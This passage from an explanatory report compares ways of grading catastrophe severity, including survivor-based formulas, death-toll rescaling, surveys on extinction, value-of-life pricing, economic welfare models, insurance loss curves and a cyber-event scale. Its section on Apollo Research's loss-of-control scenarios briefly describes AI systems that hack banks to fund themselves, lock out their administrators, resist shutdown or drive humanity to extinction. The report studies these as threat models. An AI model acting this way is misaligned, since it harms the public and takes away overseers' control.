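where D is the number of deaths, T is the total population, and S is the strength of the disaster, roughly the number it would kill if the population were unlimited. When S is small compared with T, the formula gives D ≈ S, so deaths simply follow the strength. As S grows, each further increase kills fewer additional people, because those left are the hardest to kill.

Solving the formula for S gives S = D × T ÷ survivors, so the logarithm of the strength equals the death magnitude plus the survivor score. A disaster that kills half of today's population has a strength of 8.2 billion, and one that kills 99 percent has a strength of 812 billion, about 99 times as great.

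Hanson's alternative was a hard cut-off, under which everyone dies once a disaster's strength reaches the size of the population. With his figures for war, the annual chance of an event that kills everyone is roughly one in a thousand under the hard cut-off and less than one in three million under the gradual formula. He attributed the difference to how much people vary in their ability to resist a disaster, through distance, stockpiles, intelligence, health or military strength. An AI system that deliberately hunted down survivors might remove some of those advantages, which would favour the hard cut-off.

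It is also unclear how many survivors humanity would need to recover. Hanson assumed 100 people living close together would be enough, partly because groups of about seventy seem to have colonised Polynesia and the New World. He thought their descendants could return to today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. If the survivors were scattered and unable to meet, many thousands might be necessary. A score of 7.9, for 100 survivors, could therefore mean either a slow recovery or extinction within a few generations. A lone survivor gives a finite score of 9.9, although the species would be just as doomed as if nobody were left.

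The survivor score also depends on the date of the count. In Hanson's example, only one in fifty of the people alive directly after the disruption survives the social collapse that follows, so counting after the collapse instead of before it raises the score by 1.7.

### Stretching a bounded death toll

Cirillo and Taleb ran into the limit on deaths as a statistical problem. The curve that best fitted their largest wars implied an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than exist. They therefore converted each death toll into a number with no upper limit, fitted the curve to the converted numbers, and converted the result back. The conversion is

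z = L − H ln((H − y)/(H − L))

where y is the number of deaths, H is the world's population, L is the smallest event included, and ln is the natural logarithm.

For the collapse that kills 4.1 billion of 8.2 billion people, H − y is 4.1 billion. If L is 145,000, a minimum that Cirillo and Taleb used for their rescaled data, H − L is 8.199855 billion. The fraction is then 0.50001, and its natural logarithm is −0.6931. Multiplying by −8.2 billion and adding 145,000 gives a converted toll of about 5.68 billion, compared with an actual toll of 4.1 billion.

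The same calculation gives 20.02 million for the pandemic's 20 million deaths, because z is almost equal to y at low tolls. For a disaster that kills 99 percent, z is 37.8 billion, more than four times the number of people who could die in it. For extinction, H − y is zero and z is infinite. At very high tolls, z is very nearly the survivor score multiplied by 18.9 billion.

This correction more than doubles the average toll of conflicts above the 145,000 minimum, from 17.7 million recorded deaths to 36.9 million, both scaled to the 2015 population. The recorded average is lower because the most extreme wars that the fitted curve allows have not happened.

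Cirillo and Taleb didn't offer z as a measure of how bad a war is. Anyone who used it that way would still need a moral argument for giving extinction an infinite value, because that value comes from the formula. Past wars provide little help with that argument, since the conversion raises even the Three Kingdoms toll, the largest share on record, by only about 11 percent.

### Parfit's comparison

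The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because killing the last 1 percent would also end humanity's future. Measured by share killed, the step from peace to 99 percent is 99 times as large as the step from 99 percent to everyone. On the survivor scale, the first step is 2 and the second is infinite.

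In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has positive associations, and left the cause of the deaths unspecified. They also lowered the smaller death toll to 80 percent to make recovery more plausible. This slightly favours Parfit's view, because the step from no deaths to 80 percent dead is only four times as large as the step from 80 to 100 percent.

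Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then chose which difference was greater. The study randomly assigned the 1,251 British and 855 American participants to five versions of the question. The table shows the share of eligible participants who judged the step from 80 to 100 percent to be greater.

| Version of the question | British | American |
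|---|---|---|
| Deaths, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Deaths, with a reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Deaths, with a very long and happy future for any survivors | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The results for zebras and sterility fit the claim about immediate victims, although the American result for sterility was not statistically significant. The reminder is weaker evidence, because participants read that extinction would leave humanity with no future but read no opposing argument. The happy-future version changed the outcomes, so it measures how much people value such a future if it is guaranteed.

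Among eligible Oxford students, 37 percent chose the final step without any prompt, and 77 percent chose it in the happy-future version. In a sample of 71 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause, the figures were 86 and 95 percent. Only 28 of the 71 were eligible in the unprompted version, and they came from groups already concerned about existential risk.

The experiment could not show how much greater either difference was. Someone who thought going from 80 percent dead to extinction was nearly as bad as the first 80 percent of deaths would count as not finding extinction uniquely bad. That person would still reject a scale based on deaths alone, which rates the final step as only a quarter as bad.

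Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed two American samples and one Chinese sample, of 143 to 251 people each. Between 66 and 70 percent said extinction within a century would be bad, and 7 to 9 percent said it would be good. The most popular reasons for calling it bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. In one American sample, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. The other American sample ranked it sixth among eight issues, behind law and order.

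Coleman and colleagues also asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it deserved top priority. The median answer was 20 percent. Among participants who had first answered the same question about the death of a city of one million, the median was 9.5 percent. But answering the city question first did not change their priorities when they had to choose between preventing extinction and spending on issues such as healthcare. Explicitly comparing death tolls therefore seems to have a limited effect on what people want done.

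### Whether extinction is a separate kind of loss

Hanson argues that if only expected deaths mattered, it would make little difference whether a disaster killed 99 percent of humanity or 99.9 percent. He considers extinction a further great harm because it prevents all later generations from existing. Bostrom and Cirkovic add the practical point that nobody can recover from an existential disaster or learn from it. Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that human extinction would plausibly be a far greater loss than the extinction of other species, partly because only humans have developed technologies that greatly raise populations and living standards, and only humans have a realistic prospect of settling beyond Earth.

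Other ethical theories hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering it causes. On this view, the death of everyone is worse than the death of half of humanity, but extinction itself adds no separate loss. Extinction through a painless and universal loss of fertility might not be bad at all. Most laypeople do not seem to go that far, since Coleman's participants on average considered extinction bad even without suffering, though worse with it. Bostrom and Cirkovic acknowledge that the comparison depends heavily on the weight given to possible future people, which philosophers dispute.

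The severity of extinction also depends on what the future would be like. In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans by Schubert and colleagues, those who expected a better future also tended to judge extinction worse, with a correlation of 0.51. Someone who expected mostly misery could conclude by the same reasoning that extinction would be a smaller loss, or none.

Greaves also objects to equating existential catastrophe with extinction, because humanity will go extinct sooner or later. The loss therefore depends on how early extinction comes and what would otherwise have followed, both of which are matters of degree. Hanson allows that humanity might have been about to end anyway, or that another mammal species might evolve a society we would respect within a few million years. An extinction tomorrow and one a million years from now would each kill 100 percent of the people alive and have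 an infinite survivor score, even though the second would allow a million more years of human life.

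## Pricing a catastrophe: lost output, lost wealth and the value of a life

A death count gives the attack on payment systems a severity of zero, although it costs $20 billion. Money can measure damaged businesses, ruined buildings and lost lives in one unit, but converting a disaster into dollars is hard. Economists measure the output a disaster prevents, the wealth it destroys or the value of the lives it takes. These methods can produce figures for the same event that differ by a factor of hundreds.

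### Output, wealth and lives

Output is what an economy produces in a year. Robert Barro, an economist who studies how rare disasters affect financial markets, defined a disaster as a fall of at least 15 percent in a country's output per person, and later lowered the cut-off to 10 percent. He measures the fall from the peak before the crisis to the lowest point after it. He and Tao Jin found that the sizes of these falls fit a power law, so the 10 percent line, like a line between small and large wars, does not mark a natural gap between smaller and larger falls.

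The total output lost depends on how long a fall lasts as well as how deep it is. World output fell by about 15 percent between 1929 and 1932. A fall of that size today would cost about $16.7 trillion in one year, or $334 trillion if output stayed 15 percent below its old level for twenty years. The pandemic among the seven outcomes costs $15 trillion, which is 13.5 percent of a year's world output. It passes Barro's 10 percent line if the whole loss falls in one year, but not if the loss is spread evenly over two.

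Wealth is the value of everything people own at one moment. The bank UBS puts world wealth at about $487 trillion, a little over four years of world output. Adding destroyed wealth to lost output can count the same harm twice, because the price of a factory already reflects the income its owners expect from it. Insurers use a narrower figure, the damage their policies cover.

Neither method puts a price on deaths. Governments do that with the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to cut their own risk of dying by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $14.2 million.

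That is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, for analyses with a 2025 base year. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) set the value at $9.1 million for 2012, and the department has since raised it each year in line with prices and real incomes, by 56 percent in all. Other US agencies use their own values, also around $10 million or more.

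### Twelve priced scenarios

The fullest attempt to price AI catastrophes comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They found 40 scenarios that explained in some detail how an AI system could cause a bad outcome and that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. They could find or calculate an economic cost for only 12 of these.

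The table lists the 12, with the four extinction scenarios in one row. The scores come from a formula explained below.

| Scenario | How Stix and colleagues priced it | Price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system hacks banks to fund itself | The scenario's own "billions of dollars" | $3 billion | 64.3 |
| An email assistant makes its users anxious and distrustful | Extra medical costs of anxiety in the US | $6.3 billion a year | 66.5 |
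| Grid-control systems cause blackouts | Value of undelivered electricity, US and EU | $2.26 trillion | 83.8 |
| Military AI starts a regional conflict | Trade lost in a US–China conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | 86.4 |
| A security system locks out its administrators | Hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled to the whole US | $13.3 trillion | 89.0 |
| AI helps terrorists release biological weapons | Cost of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89.3 |
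| Companies run by AI prove hard to shut down | A 15 percent fall in world output | $16.7 trillion | 89.7 |
| AI releases a highly lethal virus | 25 to 35 percent of humanity dead, at $50,000 a life | $120 trillion | 95.5 |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | Average of world wealth and an older estimate | $543.5 trillion | 100.0 |

Stix and colleagues grade each scenario on severity and on persistence, the difficulty of interrupting the harm. Interrupting the harm, in their comparison, means stopping a row of dominoes halfway. It does not include standing the fallen ones up again. They use economic cost to estimate both, on the grounds that disasters cost more when they hurt more people and when they last longer. The formula is

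score = 100 × log10(dollars) ÷ log10(5.5 × 10^14)

A cost of $1 scores 0, and $550 trillion, just above the price assigned to extinction, scores 100. The $14.4 trillion pandemic scores 89.3, which is the logarithm of its cost (13.16) divided by the logarithm of $550 trillion (14.74), times 100. Every tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points.

They then divide the scale into three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers harms that are easy to contain and cost less than $1.4 billion, which is a score of 62. This limit comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion. They adjusted that figure for inflation. The same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure, which would put the limit at 55. No scenario falls between the two limits,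 so the choice doesn't change any result here, but it would affect how real incidents are graded.

"Bounded loss of control" runs from there up to existential catastrophe and includes eight of the twelve scenarios. "Strict loss of control" is maximally severe and permanent, and its four scenarios all end in extinction. Stix and colleagues describe the boundaries as inexact. The upper boundary is illustrative because they found no published dollar figure for an existential catastrophe.

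The underlying quantity is continuous, but the middle category, "bounded", spans costs that differ by a factor of nearly 400,000. It includes both a $3 billion theft, which is less than the revenue of many companies, and a plague that kills almost a third of humanity and would permanently alter every country.

The scores are less meaningful than their decimals suggest because they depend on the unit of money. Counting in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, so that $1,000 scores 0, would move the $1.4 billion line from 62 to 52. The order of the scenarios would stay the same, but the distances between them would change. The empty first 62 points on the chart therefore don't show how much the literature ignores small harms.

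### Testing the prices

Several of the prices depend heavily on the historical event that Stix and colleagues chose for comparison. The scenario with AI-run companies describes "decades of economic dislocation", but its $16.7 trillion price, which they call extremely conservative, is based on a single year's loss at the bottom of the Great Depression. Twenty years of the same shortfall would come to $334 trillion, or 61 percent of their price for extinction. They compare a security system that locks out its administrators to Hurricane Maria, which did $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico. Much of that damage was to buildings and power lines, which a lockout would leave standing. The price range for that scenario is $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion.

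Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both axes of the Playbook's chart, severity and persistence, because the scenarios rarely describe persistence in enough detail to price it separately. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal. They consider severity and persistence roughly equivalent for these twelve scenarios, but the email assistant is a poor fit. Its effects take years to notice and spread through a large share of the population, so it is quite persistent, yet it gets nearly the lowest persistence score. Its price covers only the direct medical costs of 2.74 million extra Americans with an anxiety disorder.

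The clusters of points at extinction and around $14 trillion also partly reflect which outcomes have convenient estimates. Stix and colleagues note that extinction was easy to price because its outcome is so definite. The chart omits the 28 scenarios that they could not price.

The Playbook excludes human disempowerment because the economic effects are too uncertain. But two of its four extinction scenarios come from works about disempowerment. The philosopher Leonard Dung thinks extinction is the most likely form of permanent disempowerment, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls extinction "one salient route" to disempowerment. Stix and colleagues gave both scenarios the full price of extinction. They set no price for a future in which people survive but have no say in it, although they describe the threshold for an existential catastrophe as the point where humanity absolutely loses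 control over its future.

### Why extinction costs only 38 pandemics

Stix and colleagues price human extinction at $543.5 trillion, 38 times their $14.4 trillion price for a pandemic modelled on COVID-19. Extinction would kill over a thousand times as many people as COVID-19, which killed more than 7 million. The price ratio is much lower than the ratio of deaths because they priced the two events differently. The pandemic price measures economic losses, while the extinction price is the average of the world's wealth, $487 trillion, and a $600 trillion estimate by Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and legal scholar, in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*.

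World wealth understates the loss if all production ended, because it measures what people would pay now for assets and leaves out most of the wages that future workers would earn. A constant output of $111 trillion a year, discounted at 3 percent, has a present value of 111 ÷ 0.03, or $3,700 trillion. If output grew by 2 percent a year, the divisor would be 0.01 and the value $11,100 trillion. Both figures include only what people would have bought and sold.

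In *The Big One*, a review of the book, Parson (2007) reconstructs Posner's figure as 6 billion deaths, doubled to account for future lives, at $50,000 each. Posner accepted the usual values of a few million dollars per life, but proposed cutting them a hundredfold for risks of death below one in a million. He applied the cut to an asteroid 10 kilometres wide, which would kill everyone. For a smaller asteroid that was more likely to strike and would kill 1.5 billion people, he used $2 million a life and arrived at $3,000 trillion, five times his figure for the larger one.

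Posner also considered a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans. According to the magazine Reason, he valued each life at $7 million and added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, for a total of $1,000 trillion. This total is also higher than his price for extinction.

In these calculations, the price of an outcome depends on how likely it is, so the result does not measure severity. Parson found none of Posner's reasons for the cut persuasive. Posner argued, for example, that people tend to ignore very small risks, but they often overestimate small risks that are unfamiliar or that they dread. Parson tolerated the cut only because Posner used it to calculate lower bounds. If spending more on defence against asteroids is worthwhile even when the catastrophe is priced at $600 trillion, it is certainly worthwhile at a higher price.

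A lower bound suits that argument but is a poor point estimate of how bad extinction would be. Even Posner's rule would not reduce the value of a life for AI risk if the forecasts in the previous section are anywhere near right. The median superforecaster's 1 percent chance of extinction by 2100, from all causes, is about 1 in 8,000 a year. At Posner's ordinary value of $2 million a life, the extinction of 8.2 billion people would cost $16,400 trillion, thirty times the Playbook's figure.

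### Repricing the pandemic and extinction

The next table prices the pandemic with 20 million deaths and human extinction by several methods.

| Method | Pandemic | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost output for the pandemic, Playbook price for extinction | $15 trillion | $543.5 trillion | 36 |
| Deaths at $50,000 each | $1 trillion | $410 trillion | 410 |
| Deaths at $14.2 million each | $284 trillion | $116,440 trillion | 410 |
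| Deaths at $14.2 million, plus lost output or wealth | $299 trillion | $116,927 trillion | 391 |
| US value for the pandemic, Playbook price for extinction | $284 trillion | $543.5 trillion | 1.9 |

Using the same value per life for both events gives a price ratio of 410, the ratio of their death tolls. Multiplying deaths by a constant only changes the unit, so the result has the same weakness as a death count, which makes extinction exactly twice as costly as the death of half of humanity. The ratio falls to 36 or even 1.9 when each event has its own pricing method. A planner who compares priced scenarios from different studies therefore needs to know how each study treated deaths to interpret the ratio of the prices.

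On the Playbook's scale, the repriced pandemic scores 98 and the repriced extinction scores 116. Extinction can score above the ceiling of 100 because that ceiling was set by the price Stix and colleagues had assigned to it.

Using the US value for everyone on Earth is also questionable, because willingness to pay rises with income, and average world output per person is about $13,500, compared with about $85,000 in the United States. Scaling the US value in proportion gives about $2.3 million a life, $45 trillion for the pandemic and $18,500 trillion for extinction. These figures are closer to what people could pay, but scaling by income prices a disaster in a poor country far below one with the same death toll in a rich country.

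### When a statistical life stops working

Multiplying 8.2 billion deaths by a value of $14.2 million per statistical life gives a sum equal to more than a thousand years of world output, or about 240 times the world's wealth. Nobody could pay or receive such a sum. The value of a statistical life is a rate that economists observe when people buy and sell small risks, and there are several reasons not to extend it to large ones.

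The rate at which people trade money for risk changes as the risk grows. Parson notes that standard models give a constant value only for risks below some limit, typically around 1 in 1,000. At the same rate, the American who pays $1,420 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 would have to pay $1.42 million to remove a risk of 1 in 10. Most people do not have that much, so the amount they pay stops rising in proportion to the risk. The amount people would demand for taking on a risk instead rises faster than the risk. In Posner's example, reported by The Harvard Crimson, most people would want a very large sum, perhaps billions of dollars, to play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. That is far more than a sixth of $14.2 million.

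Extinction also removes the people whose payments define the value of a statistical life. In the usual case, 10,000 people share the cost of saving one of them, and nearly all would have lived anyway, but extinction leaves no survivors whose spending could be compared with the lives lost. The value also covers only the lives of people who are alive to pay, so it leaves out later generations unless an analyst adds them, as Posner did by doubling the death toll.

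The rate does work for small changes in the chance of extinction. A policy that lowered the chance by 1 in 100,000 would lower each person's own risk of death by the same amount, a reduction worth $142 to an average American at the official value. Many economists who write about catastrophe use the value this way to decide how much to spend on prevention.

### Economists' models of catastrophe

A lecture by the Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh, published as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), sets out the usual framework. Society's welfare W is the expected sum, over all future time, of the utility that people get from consumption:

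W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

Here c_t is consumption at time t, u is the utility it gives, and ρ is the discount rate. The survival term S_t equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 after extinction. A depression lowers c_t for some years, while extinction sets S_t to 0, so every later year contributes nothing. Leigh argues that extinction therefore differs from a recession in structure as well as in size.

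The model can represent a recession of any depth, but in it humanity either survives or goes extinct. How much worse extinction is than a long depression then depends mainly on the discount rate. Leigh points out that discounting lives at 5 percent a year would make Christopher Columbus worth more than all 8 billion people alive today. At such rates, the loss of the distant future hardly counts.

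Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, added deaths to models that had mostly treated disasters as falls in consumption. The measure is the share of consumption, w, that people would give up to be rid of a danger. It is the value of w that makes these two sides equal:

welfare with consumption (1 − w)c and no danger = welfare with consumption c and the danger

For major pandemics, w is 10 percent or more of annual consumption, partly because of the risk of an economic contraction. A society that faces pandemics will also pay considerably more to reduce other threats to its consumption, and pricing each catastrophe separately and adding up the results would miss this interaction.

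An earlier draft, *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, explains why deaths matter so much in the model. A fall in consumption takes away a little of each person's utility, whereas death takes away all of it for some people. The draft's example is the influenza pandemic of 1918–1919, which killed 3 to 5 percent of the developed world's population. If a person's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, a common ratio for Americans, then a 4 percent chance of death is equivalent to losing 7.2 years of consumption, while a 4 percent cut in consumption for one year is equivalent to losing 0.04 years.

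The ratio of 180 comes from Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that AI brings a single risk of extinction within about a decade, and that people can lower it by spending part of their income now. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1 percent and 180, the right-hand side is 0.018, which means spending about 1.8 percent of output. Only V concerns severity. The other two terms describe how likely the outcome is and how well prevention works.

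Jones's fuller calculation accounts for how spending changes both the risk and the value of further spending. His baseline assumes a 1 percent risk, half of which money could eliminate, and that spending one full year's output would remove half of that reducible half. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent. It was zero in 33 percent of them, usually because the risk was very small or spending hardly reduced it. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of output during COVID-19, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent.

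The baseline gives no weight to future generations. It counts each person's 1 percent chance of dying, regardless of whether everyone else would die too. In this calculation, a 1 percent chance of extinction is therefore exactly as bad as the certain death of a random 1 percent of humanity, about 82 million people. Many people would reject that equivalence, for the reasons Parfit gave. Jones can add a term for later generations, and a modest version of it triples the value at stake and raises the best share from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. The size of that term is a moral judgement and does not come from the economic data.

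Jones's 2024 paper, *The AI Dilemma*, asks the reverse question: how large a risk of extinction people would accept in return for economic growth of 10 percent a year. If V0 is the value of life without AI and V1 its value with AI, the largest acceptable risk is

1 − V0 ÷ V1

The largest acceptable risk depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Jones's 2025 paper uses the utility function u(c) = ū − 1/c in its standard setting, where today's consumption is 1 and ū is a constant. If 40 remaining years are worth 180 years of consumption, each year is worth 4.5, so ū is 5.5. Even unlimited consumption can raise the value of a year only from 4.5 to 5.5. Ignoring discounting, the largest acceptable risk is then 1 − 4.5 ÷ 5.5, or 18 percent, and it is lower if consumption rises slowly. But if AI doubled the length of remaining life at today's consumption,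 the acceptable risk would be 50 percent. This is why Jones finds that people might accept fairly large risks if AI also reduced mortality.

Other models are less favourable to AI. Growiec and Prettner (2025), summarised by Leigh, found that under some assumptions a typical person would prefer that nobody developed transformative AI. Economists disagree mostly about the values of the inputs, such as how much people want extra consumption and how much weight to give future people, and they cannot measure either from past catastrophes.

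### The seven outcomes in money

The last table gives a price for each of the seven test cases. The Playbook scores use the money lost, except for the collapse, which has no stated loss and is scored using the $50,000 a life that Stix and colleagues applied to the most lethal virus they considered.

| No. | Outcome | Loss as a share of one year's world output | Deaths at $14.2 million each | Playbook score |
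|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment attack | 0.02% | None | 69.9 |
| 2 | Grid failure | 0.9% | $0.28 trillion | 81.4 |
| 3 | Pandemic | 13.5% | $284 trillion | 89.4 |
| 4 | Global collapse | No figure set | $58,220 trillion | 97.1 |
| 5 | Extinction | All output, permanently | $116,440 trillion | 100.0 |
| 6 | Permanent disempowerment | A gain | None | No score |
| 7 | Conditions worse than death | No figure set | None | No score |

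Measuring costs in money distinguishes the payment attack from the other outcomes without deaths. In the grid failure, lost output costs more than three times as much as the deaths, while in the pandemic the deaths cost nineteen times as much as the lost output. A measure based on output alone therefore captures most of the grid failure's cost but misses about 95 percent of the pandemic's.

When permanent disempowerment raises incomes, each method records an improvement or nothing. Output rises, nobody dies, and people may own more than before. The logarithm in the Playbook's formula is undefined when the loss is negative. In the welfare formula, S stays at 1 and consumption rises, so calculated welfare is higher than today's even though humans have lost control of their future.

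Jones's acceptable-risk calculation illustrates the error. If incomes double under permanent disempowerment, the utility function above raises the value of a year from 4.5 to 5, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 4.5 ÷ 5, or 10 percent. According to the model, people should accept up to a one-in-ten chance of extinction to reach a future that many researchers class as an existential catastrophe. The model has no term for the ability to make collective decisions, so losing that ability doesn't lower the value it assigns to a year. Pricing the ability would require knowing what people would pay to keep it. Non-monetary measures of human influence avoid that question by tracking the ability itself.

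## Grading by insured loss

Insurers grade disasters by the insured loss, which is only the part of the cost that their policies cover. An insurer that underestimates this loss can go bankrupt, so the industry has developed detailed ways to describe how large its losses could be.

### Loss curves

Very large losses are too rare for insurers to plan for them from past claims. Insurers therefore use catastrophe models, programs that simulate thousands of possible years of hurricanes, earthquakes or cyberattacks and calculate how much a portfolio of policies would pay out in each. Ranking the simulated years by total payout produces an exceedance-probability curve, which shows the probability that a year's losses will equal or exceed any given amount.

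Insurers summarise the curve with three statistics. The average annual loss is the mean over all simulated years. The probable maximum loss is the amount that losses have a small chance, such as 1 in 100, of reaching or exceeding in any year. Tail value at risk is the average loss in years with losses at or above that amount. The table uses invented figures for two portfolios over 1,000 simulated years.

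| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in each of 900 ordinary years | $9 million | $1 million |
| Loss in each of 90 bad years | $18 million | $10 million |
| Loss in each of 9 very bad years | $27 million | $300 million |
| Loss in the worst year | $37 million | $5,500 million |
| Average annual loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Probable maximum loss, 1 in 100 | $27 million | $300 million |
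| Tail value at risk, worst 1 in 100 | $28 million | $820 million |

Portfolio A might cover burst pipes in homes across a country, with claims that vary little from year to year. Portfolio B might cover companies that all depend on one cloud provider. Few of these companies claim in most years, but nearly all claim in a year when the provider fails.

If B's worst year cost $55 billion instead of $5.5 billion, its probable maximum loss would still be $300 million, because that figure depends only on the tenth-worst year. Its tail value at risk would rise to $5.77 billion. Tail value at risk therefore reflects how bad the worst years are, provided the modellers have simulated them realistically, which is hard for kinds of disaster that have never happened. European Union rules require insurers to hold enough capital to cover a 1-in-200-year loss, which for B is also $300 million, about 5 percent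 of the $5.5 billion loss in its worst year.

All three statistics mix severity with probability, and they describe a portfolio, so the same cyberattack could be a 1-in-100-year loss for one insurer and a minor expense for another. The severity of a single event is its simulated loss before any weighting. Modellers can also match a real event to simulated ones. Lister, Lawrence and Ali report in *Cyber catastrophe modeling for DyGIST* that after an October 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business, Moody's gave insurers a weighted selection of similar simulated events to run against their own portfolios. Moody's sells these models, and the article advertises them.

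### A hurricane scale for cyberattacks

The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that insurers helped to set up, grades cyber events on a scale from 1 to 5 modelled on hurricane categories. It grew out of a dispute over cyber war. In 2022 Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where insurers share large risks, ordered its members to exclude cyber war from their cover, which raised the question of who would decide whether a foreign state was behind an attack. Edward Lewis, one of the Centre's founders, explains in Computer Weekly's *Cyber Monitoring Centre develops hurricane scale to count cost of cyber attacks* that a group of lawyers and the insurer CFC concluded the scale of an attack mattered more than who had launched it.

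The Centre began grading in February 2025. It grades each event by the number of organisations that lost at least £1,000 in their UK operations and by those organisations' total loss, including interrupted business, the cost of responding to the attack, and extortion payments (IT Brew, *UK’s CMC to rank cyber incident severity*, 2025). The Centre leaves out fines, legal liability and harm to individuals, partly because those figures are rarely available soon after an event (Muncaster, *A Cyber-Richter Scale*, 2025).

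A grid combines the size of the loss with the number of organisations affected. A loss of £1 billion to £5 billion that affects more than 2,700 organisations is in Category 3, and a loss above £5 billion that affects more than 136,000 organisations is in Category 5. Published descriptions of the bottom of the scale differ. Computer Weekly puts Category 1 below £100 million, while Lewis (2025), in *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*, starts it at £100 million.

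In its first year, the Cyber Monitoring Centre graded two events. It put the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op in Category 2, with a combined loss of £270 million to £440 million. It put the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in Category 3, and estimated that it cost £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) and affected more than 5,000 organisations (Cyber Monitoring Centre, 2025).

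Most of the JLR estimate is lost production. The Centre calculated that each week without production cost JLR's UK manufacturing £108 million in lost profit and fixed costs, or £540 million over the five-week shutdown. It then assumed a steady recovery from 8 October to early January. If output started from almost nothing, the recovery period would cost JLR nearly £700 million more, before any catch-up production. Each extra month of recovery would add about £230 million. The Centre published its estimate in October, so much of the total was a forecast.

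Before its launch, the Centre also tried the scale on three earlier events. The 2023 breach of the file-transfer service MOVEit exposed the data of about 64 million people but had very little economic effect on the UK. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which disabled Windows computers worldwide in 2024, reached Category 3. The 2024 attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, was in Category 2, which reflects only the financial loss. According to Muncaster, at least two patients suffered long-term harm, and Ciaran Martin, who chairs the Centre's technical committee, called the attack one of the most damaging of recent years in human terms.

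The top category, Category 5, starts at £5 billion, which is less than 0.2 percent of the UK's annual output, and has no upper limit. An attack that cost £6 billion and one that cost £600 billion could both be in it. In Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US*, Martin says that an attack by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that has placed itself inside infrastructure networks in Asia and the United States, would be a Category 5. That puts it above the JLR attack but doesn't indicate how much more it would cost.

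Lewis hopes that insurers will eventually use the categories in their policies to define the limits of cover. An insurer might exclude everything from Category 4 upwards. The insurance director Ed Ventham, whom Muncaster interviewed, worries that insurers would use the scale to add exclusions, though he thinks these could be clearer than the current ones. The lack of an upper limit would not affect such a clause, but the boundaries between categories would. The Centre's range for JLR fits within Category 3, but the range for an event of about £5 billion would cross a boundary, and companies' payouts could depend on which category the committee chose.

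### How much of a loss insurers cover

The Centre estimates economic losses, whether or not they were insured. Grading by insured loss would rank the smaller of the two 2025 events above the larger one. Marks & Spencer received £100 million from its insurers. JLR, which suffered the larger event, reportedly had no cyber insurance, and the UK government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to it.

Two surveys of a wider range of incidents suggest that gaps are common, although both come from companies that sell cyber risk products. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Cyberwrite compared 26 well-documented attacks with insurers' records of 69,683 claims and found losses up to 140 times its benchmark for the top claims. The 26 were major attacks, so the comparison doesn't show what fraction of a typical loss goes unpaid. *OT Cyberattacks Cost About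 $1 Million* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey by the security company Claroty in which 23 percent of respondents listed an insurance claim among the results of their most serious incident. The survey report doesn't specify whether companies without an incident also answered.

Insurers also use "systemic" in a narrower sense than the Centre does. The Centre called the JLR attack a systemic event because its losses spread through suppliers. Uddagiri, in *Introducing Moody's RMS™ Cyber Solutions Version 10.0*, writes that 2025 produced no true systemic event. For an insurer, the danger is thousands of policyholders claiming at once, as in Portfolio B.

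### Scenarios and exclusions for AI

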